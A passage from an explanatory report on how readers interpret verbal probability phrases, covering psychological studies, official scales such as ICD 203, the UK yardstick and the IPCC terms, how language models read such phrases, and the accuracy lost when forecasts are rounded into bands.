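Readers can give widely different answers because each has a definite number in mind and the numbers differ, or because they all have the same vague range in mind and pick a figure from it more or less at random. In the first case, people will confidently misunderstand each other, as Kent's Board did. In the second, the phrase would carry little information, but readers could all recognize that.

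A single number per person can't distinguish between these explanations, so the psychologist Thomas Wallsten and colleagues (1986) showed people a series of probabilities, displayed as coloured sectors on a spinner, and had them judge how well a given phrase described each one. One reader's judgements of one phrase form a curve called a membership function. Its value is 1 at probabilities the phrase fits perfectly, 0 at those it doesn't fit at all, and in between at those it fits partly. A value of 0.5 at 60% means that the reader thinks the phrase is a middling description of a 60% chance, not that the event has a 50% chance of happening.

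Wintle and colleagues built a simpler version from the lowest, best and highest figures that their participants gave. The curve rises in a straight line from 0 at the lowest figure to 1 at the best figure, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the highest. For a probability p between the lowest and best figures, the membership value is

(p − lowest) ÷ (best − lowest)

and for p between the best and highest figures it is

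(highest − p) ÷ (highest − best).

Suppose Ann thinks "likely" covers probabilities from 55% to 85% and fits 70% best, while Ben thinks it covers 65% to 95% and fits 80% best. Their membership values and the average of the two are as follows.

| Probability | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
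| 90% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The average curve is flat between 70% and 80%, as if "likely" fitted all those probabilities equally well, though neither Ann nor Ben thinks so. It also spans 40 percentage points, while each of their own curves spans 30. Anyone who saw only the average would overestimate how vague the word is to each of them and miss that they disagree.

Wallsten and colleagues found that each person's curves were wide and stayed fairly stable when the researchers measured them again, but differed a good deal from one person to the next. So readers have their own settled meanings for these phrases, and each meaning covers a range of probabilities.

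In Kucharski's quiz, the same people compared pairs of phrases and put a number on each phrase, which allows a rough check on how vague the phrases are. *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis that Anthropic's language model Claude carried out and wrote up without human direction, looked at whether people's choices matched their own numbers. The choice matched 99% of the time when someone's numbers for two phrases were more than 40 points apart, but only 73% of the time when they were within 5 points. In 473 direct comparisons of "likely" with "probable", people picked "likely" 53% of the time. Yet ranking all 19 phrases by people's choices gave almost the same order as ranking them by their median numbers. This suggests that people largely agree on the order of probability phrases but differ over how far apart they are.

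The numbers people give in these surveys are also vague. More than half the answers in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten, almost a third ended in five, and one respondent in five gave only round numbers. Someone who answers "20%" for "unlikely" may well mean "about 15% to 25%". Part of the apparent agreement on 20% comes from people rounding to the same figure, and some of the small differences between answers are probably noise.

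### Common events and rare ones

Researchers who used the same phrase for very different events found that people's readings of it changed. Wark's results suggested that context hardly mattered. He repeated some of his expressions inside sentences from real intelligence papers, and the most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the phrases alone. But he used one sentence for most of these expressions and never used the same phrase for two very different events.

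How people read a phrase depends partly on the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen. Wallsten, Samuel Fillenbaum and James Cox (1986) gave weather forecasters medical scenarios in which a doctor used a probability phrase about a more or a less common condition. The forecasters used phrases with fixed numerical meanings in their own work, but in the medical scenarios they read the same phrase as a higher probability when the condition was common. Wintle and colleagues note that outside their usual context, people with this kind of training vary as much as anyone else in how they read such phrases.

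This isn't necessarily a mistake. If a friend says there is "a good chance" of rain in a desert, it makes sense to assume she means a good chance by desert standards. A listener who wants to know how likely rain is should also combine her remark with what he already knows. But two listeners who disagree about how common an event is will then read the same phrase differently. The listeners in the experiments could at least have looked up the frequency.

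### Severe events and tactful speakers

The severity of an event also affects how people read a phrase, but this effect is hard to isolate because severe events tend to be rare. If people read "a slight chance of cancer" as a lower probability than "a slight chance of a cold", they may be responding only to colds being more common. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton (1990) pointed out that earlier work had confused the two influences, and tried to measure them separately. Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) then ran three experiments, mostly about environmental hazards, that varied how bad an event's consequences would be but not how common the event was. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* lists both papers among those supporting the conclusion that, with the base rate held fixed, people read a phrase as a higher probability when the consequences are worse.

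Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) proposed that the reason is tact. Their participants imagined a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop either insomnia or deafness. "Possibly" can express real doubt, or it can soften bad news that the doctor is fairly sure of. Participants more often thought the doctor was being tactful when the news was deafness, and those who thought so gave higher probabilities. On this explanation, listeners adjust upwards because they sensibly infer that people say "possibly" about deafness when they would say "probably" about insomnia, not because fear makes them overestimate the risk.

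The adjustment depends on who is speaking, because a doctor has reason to soften bad news for a patient, while an automatic alarm can't soften it. The experiment doesn't show how listeners respond when they suspect a speaker of exaggerating, but by the same reasoning they would adjust downwards.

### Phrases that point up and phrases that point down

Two phrases can suggest the same probability and still leave readers with different impressions. "There is a small possibility of a flood" directs attention to the flood happening, and "a flood is unlikely" directs it to the flood not happening. Psychologists call this directionality, and *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on it with 4,150 participants.

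In the first experiment, 301 British residents read statements about climate risks. On average they took "unlikely" to mean 19% and "there is a small possibility" to mean 15%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. They then completed a sentence saying that an area had a small possibility of flooding, or was unlikely to flood, "because...". Of those given "unlikely", 91% chose a reason against flooding, such as the area being far from the river. Of those given "a small possibility", only 21% did. A second experiment with 481 people produced a wider gap, 97% against 20%. In both experiments, readers chose reasons against the event more often after "unlikely", even though on average they took it to mean a slightly higher probability.

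The wording also changed what readers thought about the speaker. In the second experiment, 48% believed that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with her colleagues, compared with 22% when she said there was "a small possibility". People often do use "unlikely" to contradict someone. Juanchich and colleagues cite earlier work which found that speakers more often described a 30% chance as "unlikely" if an earlier estimate had been 50%, and as "a chance" if it had been 10%. A researcher who puts AI catastrophe at 10% could honestly call it unlikely when talking to someone who says 50%, and a real chance to someone who says 1%. People who each heard only one of these conversations would form different ideas of what she believes.

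Direction can also affect decisions. In a computer game described in the same paper, fewer people evacuated an area when they heard that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they heard that it had "a small probability". Wintle and colleagues describe a medical example in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as endorsed one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a control group had assigned both phrases the same numerical probability.

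Numbers have a direction too. In the fifth experiment, with 802 people, a probability of 10–33% drew attention to the chance that the event would happen, much as "a small probability" did. Replacing "unlikely" with a percentage therefore changes the emphasis as well as the precision. It is less clear whether it also changes how people feel, because participants reported about the same level of concern whichever wording they read.

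Readers also disagree more about negative phrases. Across all the conditions that Wintle and colleagues tested, answers for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, against 13 for "likely". The researchers suggest that people get more practice at judging events that happen than events that don't. Readers also don't treat the two words as exact opposites. In the studies that Mosteller and Youtz pooled, the average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, not 100%.

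### When the event is human extinction

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares how people read the same phrase when it describes human extinction and when it describes a milder event. The studies of severity used illnesses and environmental hazards, and their results may not carry over to extinction. If they do, some influences would raise the probability people read into a sentence like "there is a serious chance that AI will cause human extinction", and others would lower it.

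The severity of extinction should raise the probability people read into a phrase, since few outcomes are worse. The base rate should lower it, because humanity has never gone extinct and most people have no experience of anything similar. The effect of tact depends on what the listener thinks of the speaker. A listener who sees a worried scientist choosing her words carefully may assume that she privately thinks the odds are higher, while one who sees a company advertising its product's power or a campaigner seeking attention may assume they are lower. Direction may matter less than usual, since extinction goes beyond what most people expect, and Juanchich and colleagues found that direction had a weaker effect on perceived scientific agreement when a projection went beyond what participants already expected.

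These influences are unlikely to cancel out exactly, and they would differ between readers. Two listeners may agree fairly well on how common headaches are but disagree widely about how plausible it is that a machine could kill everyone. Wintle and colleagues cite studies of climate reports in which people's readings of probability phrases correlated with their ideology and their prior beliefs about climate change. If AI is similar, someone who already worries about it will read "serious chance" as a large number, someone who thinks the worry is silly will read it as a small one, and both will feel that the speaker has roughly confirmed their view. The phrase would then be least informative to the people whose minds the speaker was trying to change.

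An inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers could show people the same sentence about AI, changing only whether the outcome is a recession, a war or extinction, and ask what probability they think the speaker meant and what probability they believe themselves. Both questions would matter because a sceptical reader may understand that the speaker means 30% but not believe it, and changing the wording won't remove that disagreement about AI.

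### Why speakers prefer words anyway

People keep using probability words, despite their unreliability, partly because speakers and listeners want different things. As David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten discuss in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (1995), people prefer to give information about uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. The same person may want a percentage from her doctor and then tell her family that the operation will "probably" go well.

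Speakers have reasonable grounds for using words. Words are easier to produce, and they seem to suit vague knowledge. Wintle and colleagues list several reasons, including the wish to avoid an "illusion of rigor", which is close to the complaint that the "poets" made to Kent. The membership functions give this some support. If a speaker's belief covers a range of probabilities, a word that also covers a range may describe it better than 37% does, though "somewhere between 20% and 50%" would too.

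Whether people prefer words or numbers also depends on what they know. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* compared uncertainty from a speaker's own ignorance, from the tendencies of a particular person or thing, and from known frequencies. Participants used numbers more often for known frequencies and words more often for the other two. In its third experiment, where all the uncertainties were equally precise, most of this difference disappeared. So people seem to choose words mainly because what they know is imprecise. Nobody has frequencies to report for AI catastrophe, so even candid speakers would probably use words.

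People also use vague words because they protect against blame. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom the Mauboussins quote in their Harvard Business Review article, says that "vague verbiage gives you political safety". Good Judgment explains that a pundit who says something "could" happen can take credit if it does, and can point out that he only said "could" if it doesn't. His forecast can't be scored. A forecaster who says 80% has to explain herself if, over many forecasts, her 80% events keep failing to happen.

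Words don't always protect a speaker, though. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, the psychologists Robert Collins and David Mandel (2019) tested how people judge forecasters once the outcome is known. When a forecaster had given a low probability and the event happened anyway, she kept more credibility if she had used a number instead of words. When the event didn't happen, words did better. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. A forecaster who mainly fears losing credibility over a disaster she called improbable therefore has a selfish reason to state a number, because "10%" shows more clearly than "unlikely" that she had allowed for the disaster.

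In their second experiment, Collins and Mandel found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that numbers did the opposite. This helps explain why listeners can feel well served by a phrase they have misread. An official who hears "unlikely" learns that her adviser doesn't think she needs to act. If she trusts his judgement about what is worth acting on, she may not care whether he meant 5% or 25%. But if she would have set a different threshold for acting, he has told her his decision without the probability she needs to make her own.

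### How language models read and use the phrases

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write more and more of the probability phrases that people read. An early comparison, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of 17 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 newer and older models to put a number on each of 11 phrases, ten times per phrase, and compared the answers with the human readings pooled by Mosteller and Youtz.

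Overall, the models interpreted the phrases much as people do. They put them in the same order and gave the expected answers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Like people, they disagreed most about "possible", which they put at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. They read most of the other phrases as slightly more probable than people do. The gap may be a little larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", but the difference averaged only about 2 percentage points, and Petridis and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent without bringing different models' answers closer together. It also produced some strange failures, such as a small model that, when asked about "almost certain", estimated how likely anyone was to type that exact question and answered 1%.

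The researchers also tested whether models interpret phrases the same way they use them. They gave a model a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and then separately asked what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answer was on average 4.5 points from the original number. Four of the smaller models were off by more than 25 points on average, which is the error a model would make by always answering 50.

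How a model reads a phrase also depends on its own beliefs about the event. Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models had to report how confident a speaker was in a statement. The models gave the same phrase a higher number when they took the statement to be true. People do this too, but the effect was substantially larger in models.

A model's reading of a phrase may not match how it uses the phrase in its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had models answer test questions while expressing doubt in words, then calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were right. On science questions, the best number for "very likely" in GPT-4o's answers was about 36%, while people read the phrase as about 85%. For "almost certain" it was 68%, while people read it as 92%. For "likely" it was zero,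 which is hard to take literally. The method divides credit among phrases when an answer contains several and is unreliable for rare ones, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The general mismatch is more believable because it also appeared in a simpler test on school mathematics problems, where using human readings of GPT-4o's phrases to identify its wrong answers worked worse than guessing.

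The results of Duan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, at least, did not use the same scale to choose probability words as it did to interpret them. This complicates a warning from Petridis and colleagues. They argue that because models attach a higher number to "unlikely" than people do, a patient told by a chatbot that side effects are "unlikely" will infer a lower risk than the model estimated. That would follow if the model used the same scale for both tasks.

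## Does an official scale of probability words solve the problem?

An organisation whose readers misunderstand its probability words can publish a table defining them. Kent never got his colleagues to adopt his table, but American and British intelligence analysts now have official scales. So does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Each scale has seven main terms.

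| United States (ICD 203) | United Kingdom (Probability Yardstick) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
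| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

All three scales are still in force. The American scale is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Later amendments to the directive dealt with matters such as training and an ombudsman. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it in 2026, though ODNI was reviewing all such policies. The current British text is the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the climate scale in *Guidance Note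 for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The IPCC is now working on its seventh report, and its background material for workshops on that report still cites the 2010 note as its uncertainty guidance (IPCC, 2026).

The scales differ. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. An official who had learned one scale would misread reports that used another.

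The official scales also divide up the range of probabilities differently. The American bands meet, while the British ones leave gaps, as Kent's did. An analyst using the British scale has no term for a chance of exactly 50%. The IPCC's ranges are nested. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so a finding that is "very likely" is also "likely". As Wintle and colleagues point out, a reader could easily assume that "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

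The British government says its analysts use words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. It also says it chose terms and ranges to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The match is poor for "realistic possibility", which had a median answer of 60% in Kucharski's quiz, well above the official range. No other phrase divided people more. Mastrandrea and colleagues, by contrast, prefer a full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95%, without any of the terms in the table, when authors have enough information to give one.

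### Do readers follow the table?

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers on the probability words. The answers differed markedly from the official ranges. According to a review of this research in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, giving people the table of official ranges reduced the mismatch only slightly.

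The problem extends beyond Americans and English. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported results from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences, including one saying it was "very likely" that heat waves would become more frequent. Some could click a link to the official table, while others saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

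Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the American scale, using eight sentences from real intelligence reports. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw only the words, one could open the table in a new window, one could hover over a phrase to see its range, and one saw the range in brackets beside the phrase. All participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability they thought the writers meant.

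The next table shows how often people's best figures fell inside the official range. The first row comes from Wintle and colleagues' report of an American survey that Budescu's group published in 2012. The last row comes from *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), in which Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the Wintle data with stricter rules for excluding missing and inconsistent answers.

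| Test | Words alone | Table available | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, IPCC scale (2012) | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| 24 countries, IPCC scale (2014) | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Mostly Australian public, US scale (2019) | 59% | 64% | 82% |
| The same answers, reanalysed (2021) | 60% | 67% | 83% |

The American scale does much better than the IPCC's, mostly because its ranges are closer to what people already take the words to mean. Nearly 60% of readings fell within those ranges even when people couldn't see them. Most people take "likely" to mean 70% or 75%, which is inside the American band of 55–80%. The IPCC's "very likely" starts at 90%, higher than many people would put it unprompted. A table seems to work best when it matches readers' existing interpretations, and even then, making it available raised the share of readings within its ranges by only five to seven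 points.

One reason is that people rarely look at the scale. In the Wintle experiment, only 47% of those who could open the table ever did, and those who did opened it for an average of two sentences out of eight. Across the whole group, that is about one sentence in eight, the same rate at which participants in the 24-country study clicked on the link. These participants were members of the public seeing the scale for the first time. Officials who see it every week may do better, but these experiments didn't test that.

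Wintle and colleagues also compared the whole range that each person gave with the official one. They divided the width of the overlap by the total width the two ranges covered. If someone thinks "likely" means 60–75%, that range lies entirely within the official 55–80% but scores only 15 ÷ 25, or 60%. Mandel and Irwin thought this unfairly lowered the scores of readers who were more precise, so they divided the overlap by the width of the reader's own range, which gives this person 100%. Under their formula, average agreement rose from 32% to 51% for words alone, from 39% to 60% for the table and from 66% to 82% for numbers in the sentence. The three formats ranked in the same order under both formulas.

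### The pull towards the middle

Readers who miss the official range tend to err towards 50%. Budescu (2016), summarising the research for the IPCC, wrote that in all the samples people read its statements as much closer to 50% than intended. Fordham University, where he works, reported that the vast majority of participants in the 24-country study took "very likely" to mean around 70%, although the IPCC means more than 90%. In the 2012 American survey, the average reading was 54% for "likely" and 44% for "unlikely", a difference of ten points.

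Part of this is arithmetic, because anyone who misreads a word that officially means 99–100% must guess too low. Suppose nine readers take a phrase to mean 95% and one takes it to mean 45%. The average is 90%, although nobody gave that answer and nine of the ten didn't shift toward the middle at all. A few answers that are far off can therefore move the average toward the middle, just as a general habit of caution can.

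Another part comes from how the IPCC scale looked on the page. Wintle and colleagues cite work by Adam Harris and others that found people gave readings further from 50% when they saw both ends of a range, such as 66–100%, than when they saw only "> 66%". A reader who sees "> 66%" may well settle on a number just above 66.

Wintle and colleagues used the American scale and found no pull toward 50% for moderate words like these. The average reading of "likely" in their intelligence sentences was 73%, slightly further from 50% than the official band's midpoint of 67.5%. "Unlikely" averaged 29%, against a midpoint of 32.5%. Only the strongest phrases showed the pull. People gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official one and "almost certainly" a lower one. An author who uses the strongest available phrase for a very small risk of disaster will therefore probably lead readers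 to overestimate it. Adding numbers to the sentence helps most with the most extreme terms, for which it doubled the share of correct readings in the 24-country study.

### Putting the number in the sentence

A range printed beside the word clearly works best of all the formats. The test was fairly easy, though, because participants had to say what the authors meant while the authors' range was on the screen, so they could copy it. Surprisingly, nearly one in five of their best estimates still fell outside the range.

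Mandel and Irwin warn of a different danger, that readers may mistake the range that defines a word for the analyst's own estimate. In the sentence "It is likely [55–80%] that they will attack next week," the brackets only define "likely", but a reader may reasonably think they give the chance of this attack. If the analyst actually thinks the chance is 75–85%, the reader has been given a precise-looking but wrong range. The analyst can't fix this by choosing another word, because 75–85% falls partly in "likely" and partly in "very likely".

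They suggest dropping the words and giving the analyst's own range. In their experiment with 1,202 people, which used NATO's scale, readers' interpretations matched the intended meaning significantly better when they saw ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw words alone. If readers understand the ranges without the words, the official vocabulary adds little.

Between 2004 and 2011, Alan Barnes had a Canadian intelligence unit add a figure out of ten to its forecasts, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues relate that his analysts resisted at first, particularly against percentages, because readers might think someone had calculated them. They got used to it, and Barnes reported that using numbers made them pay more attention to their judgements. This is one manager's account of his own reform, but it does show that working analysts can accept using numbers.

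*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) proposes keeping the probability words but setting their official ranges to match how people already use them, as measured in studies. That should reduce the number of readers who misread a word because they take it in its usual sense. It can't do much for a phrase like "realistic possibility", because readers have no shared usage to measure.

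An official scale may help writers more than readers. British analysts are supposed to use the yardstick partly to avoid sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which imply a judgement without stating one. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses a finding, which would have exposed the split on Kent's Board. Their reason is that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

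### Probability and confidence

Official reports may also describe an analyst's confidence in a judgement as "high", "moderate" or "low", and readers can mistake these words for probabilities. They describe the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement, not how likely the event is. An analyst with a single unreliable informant may think an attack is 90% likely but have low confidence in that figure. The British guidance connects confidence with how susceptible a judgement is to change, which makes confidence close to resilience.

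American analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because a statement like "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can confuse a hurried reader. IPCC authors follow a more complicated system. They choose one of five confidence levels based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". If authors give a likelihood without mentioning confidence, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high, a convention they are unlikely to guess. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood notes criticism that the panel's own authors applied the system inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

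American intelligence agencies learned from Iraq that loose confidence language can do harm. A paper from the National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used such language without explaining it. After the failure of that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed "uncertainties or confidence". The first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

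Agencies that have an official scale may still not use it for their main conclusions. The American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, published in January 2017, included the seven-band scale of likelihood in an annex, but the agencies stated their main conclusions in terms of confidence. They had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that he had tried to help Donald Trump's chances, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence.

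The annex gave no percentage for "moderate confidence", because confidence isn't on that scale. The NSA might have thought the conclusion 95% likely but relied on sources it couldn't fully corroborate, or it might have thought the conclusion 65% likely, and the published wording fits both. Readers also can't tell from it whether the agencies disagreed about Putin's aims or only about the quality of the evidence. The annex did explain that high confidence is not certainty, but a warning like that is easy to miss. The agencies could have given a likelihood in a separate sentence without breaking the rule. They could have done so even though the events were in the past, since people can be unsure about past events too, and the British yardstick explicitly covers whether something "has occurred".

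### Five extinction estimates on each scale

Suppose five researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 10% and 50%, and each has to report it using an official scale. The IPCC column below gives the narrowest main term that fits each estimate. The last column uses the five likelihood scores in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, part of Britain's National Risk Register, which covers emergencies such as droughts and storms.

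| Estimate | US scale | UK yardstick | IPCC | UK risk register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely | 1 (below 0.2%) |
| 0.5% | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely | 2 (0.2–1%) |
| 3% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Very unlikely | 3 (1–5%) |
| 10% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely | 4 (5–25%) |
| 50% | Roughly even chance | No term | About as likely as not | 5 (above 25%) |

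The American scale starts at 1%, so it doesn't cover the two lowest estimates. An analyst would probably still write "almost no chance" for them, which would make them look the same as 3%. On the British yardstick, three of the researchers would all report a "remote chance", though one of them thinks extinction is thirty times as likely as another does. The 50% estimate falls in a gap on the yardstick, so the researcher who gave it has to choose between "realistic possibility" and "likely".

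The IPCC's scale is finer at the low end but puts 3% and 10% in the same category. The IPCC sometimes allows an extra term, "extremely unlikely" (0–5%), which would separate them. But because the ranges are nested, all four of the lower estimates also count as "unlikely", and a researcher who used only that word would not have broken any rule.

The American scale has the same problem of tone as Kent's table. An analyst who agreed with Carlsmith's revised estimate of just above 10% would have to call the risk "very unlikely".

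The risk register separates all five. Its boundaries are 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%, each five times the one before, so it separates small probabilities by their ratios. But it gives everything above 25% the same score, including 30% and 90%. That suits officials who plan for rare emergencies, whereas intelligence analysts mostly need to say whether something will probably happen. The intelligence scales work poorly here partly because their designers had other questions in mind. A table of words for AI risk could copy the register's spacing, but most readers still wouldn't open it.

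Britain already combines probability words with numbers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials score the likelihood of malicious risks, such as terrorist and cyber attacks, with the intelligence yardstick. The yardstick's bottom band, up to about 5%, covers three of the register's five likelihood scores, so officials need a percentage to choose among them.

### What official assessments of AI do

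Official writing about AI has no common practice for expressing probability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the probability yardstick in its January 2024 assessment of AI and cyber attacks, and printed the scale for readers. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks, a forecast about a near-term trend that fell well within the top band.

The first International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, said that experts disagree about the risk that people lose control of AI. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. If "likely" had its IPCC meaning, the second group would put the risk at 66% or more, while on the American scale they could mean 55%. "Modest likelihood"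 isn't on any of the three scales.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, but it doesn't set a vocabulary for doing so. The estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and companies may present them as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. One of the code's examples pairs a probability of "unlikely" with a "high" impact, and another uses a percentage range. Two companies could therefore both report a catastrophe as "unlikely" and comply, even if one meant 0.5% and the other 30%.

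## How much accuracy is lost when precise probabilities are rounded?

An analyst who believes the probability is 25% loses some accuracy by writing "unlikely", even if every reader takes the word to mean 32.5%, the midpoint of its American range. But if her figure was mostly a guess, rounding it loses very little accuracy and could even improve the estimate.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts from the Good Judgment Project lost when they were rounded. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Each person had made at least 25 forecasts in a year and had given them as percentages.

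### What the tournament data show

The researchers calculated Brier scores for the original percentages, rounded each percentage to the midpoint of its band, and calculated the scores again. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%. The rounding error is the percentage by which the score got worse. If a group's average score on a question rose from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding error was 25%.

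The researchers calculated the accuracy lost to rounding separately for each question, because thousands of forecasts about one election are not independent tests. That cut their sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions, which makes their claims of statistical significance more believable.

The researchers tried rounding to four scales. The first has two bands, to represent phrases like "we assess", which imply only that something is probably true. The second has three, for low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. The third is an older American scale with seven equal bands, and the fourth is the current American scale, which has narrower bands at the ends.

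| Scale | All forecasters: mean (median) rounding error | Superforecasters: mean (median) rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Current US scale | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

For most people, the loss on the current US scale is small. It is 0.7% of the average Brier score of 0.153, or about 0.001. The loss is statistically significant because it turned up consistently, but it would rarely change a decision. Untrained people working alone lost 0.5%, and trained people working in teams lost 0.8%. The study is good evidence against reducing forecasts to "we assess" or "moderate confidence", but weak evidence against the seven-band scale, at least for ordinary forecasters.

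The superforecasters' figures look much larger, partly because their scores were already so low. If one of them says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. On a two-band scale, her 2% becomes 25% and her score becomes 0.0625, an increase of more than 15,000%. A few questions like that can raise the mean percentage increase a lot. The 562% can't be the rise in their average score of 0.093, because that would put the average at about 0.62, and a forecaster who says only 25% or 75% can't score worse than 0.5625. The medians better represent a typical question. On the current US scale, the superforecasters' median loss was only 1.7%.

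Superforecasters' mean loss also falls from 40.4% on the older scale to 6.1% on the current one. They often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, where the current scale has narrow bands. An agency can therefore keep its seven phrases and recover much of the lost accuracy by choosing better boundaries.

### Why wide bands cost so much

A short calculation explains the pattern in the table. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives an event a probability p, but her report says b instead. The expected Brier score of the report is

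p(1 − b)² + (1 − p)b²

If she had reported p itself, her expected score would have been p(1 − p). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

expected loss = (p − b)²

Rounding 65% to 67.5%, the middle of the American band for "likely", produces a squared error of 0.025², or about 0.0006. With three equal bands, 65% would be rounded to 50%. That is six times as far, so the squared error would be 36 times as large, at 0.15², or 0.0225.

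If forecasts are spread evenly across a band of width w, the average loss is w²/12. That is 0.0017 for seven equal bands, 0.0093 for three and 0.0208 for two. Actual losses from the widest bands were larger, partly because forecasts bunch at the ends of the scale. In the tournament, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%.

By this formula, going from seven equal bands to three should multiply the loss by about 5.4. The median losses in the table grew by a factor of 6.1 for all forecasters and 5.4 for superforecasters, so the formula fits fairly well. In their 2019 chapter on the same data, Mellers and colleagues give the superforecasters' mean loss with seven equal bands as 10.4% rather than 40.4%. If 10.4% were right, going to three bands would have multiplied the mean loss by almost 23, far more than the formula predicts, so 40.4% is probably the right figure.

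### Readers add to the loss

The tournament study assumes that every reader recovers the midpoint of the band, but real readers recover many different numbers. If their readings have a mean m and a variance v (the average squared distance from that mean), the expected loss becomes

(p − m)² + v

The left-hand term is the cost of readers being wrong on average, and v is the cost of their disagreeing with one another.

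Kent put the odds of an invasion of Yugoslavia at 65%. If three readers took his "serious possibility" to mean 20%, 50% and 80%, their average would be 50%, with a squared error of 0.15², or 0.0225. Adding the variance of their readings, 0.06, gives a total loss of 0.0825. That is more than a hundred times the 0.0006 Kent would have lost if he had written "likely" on the current scale and everyone had read it as 67.5%. Most of the loss comes from disagreement between the readers, and would remain even if their average were exactly right.

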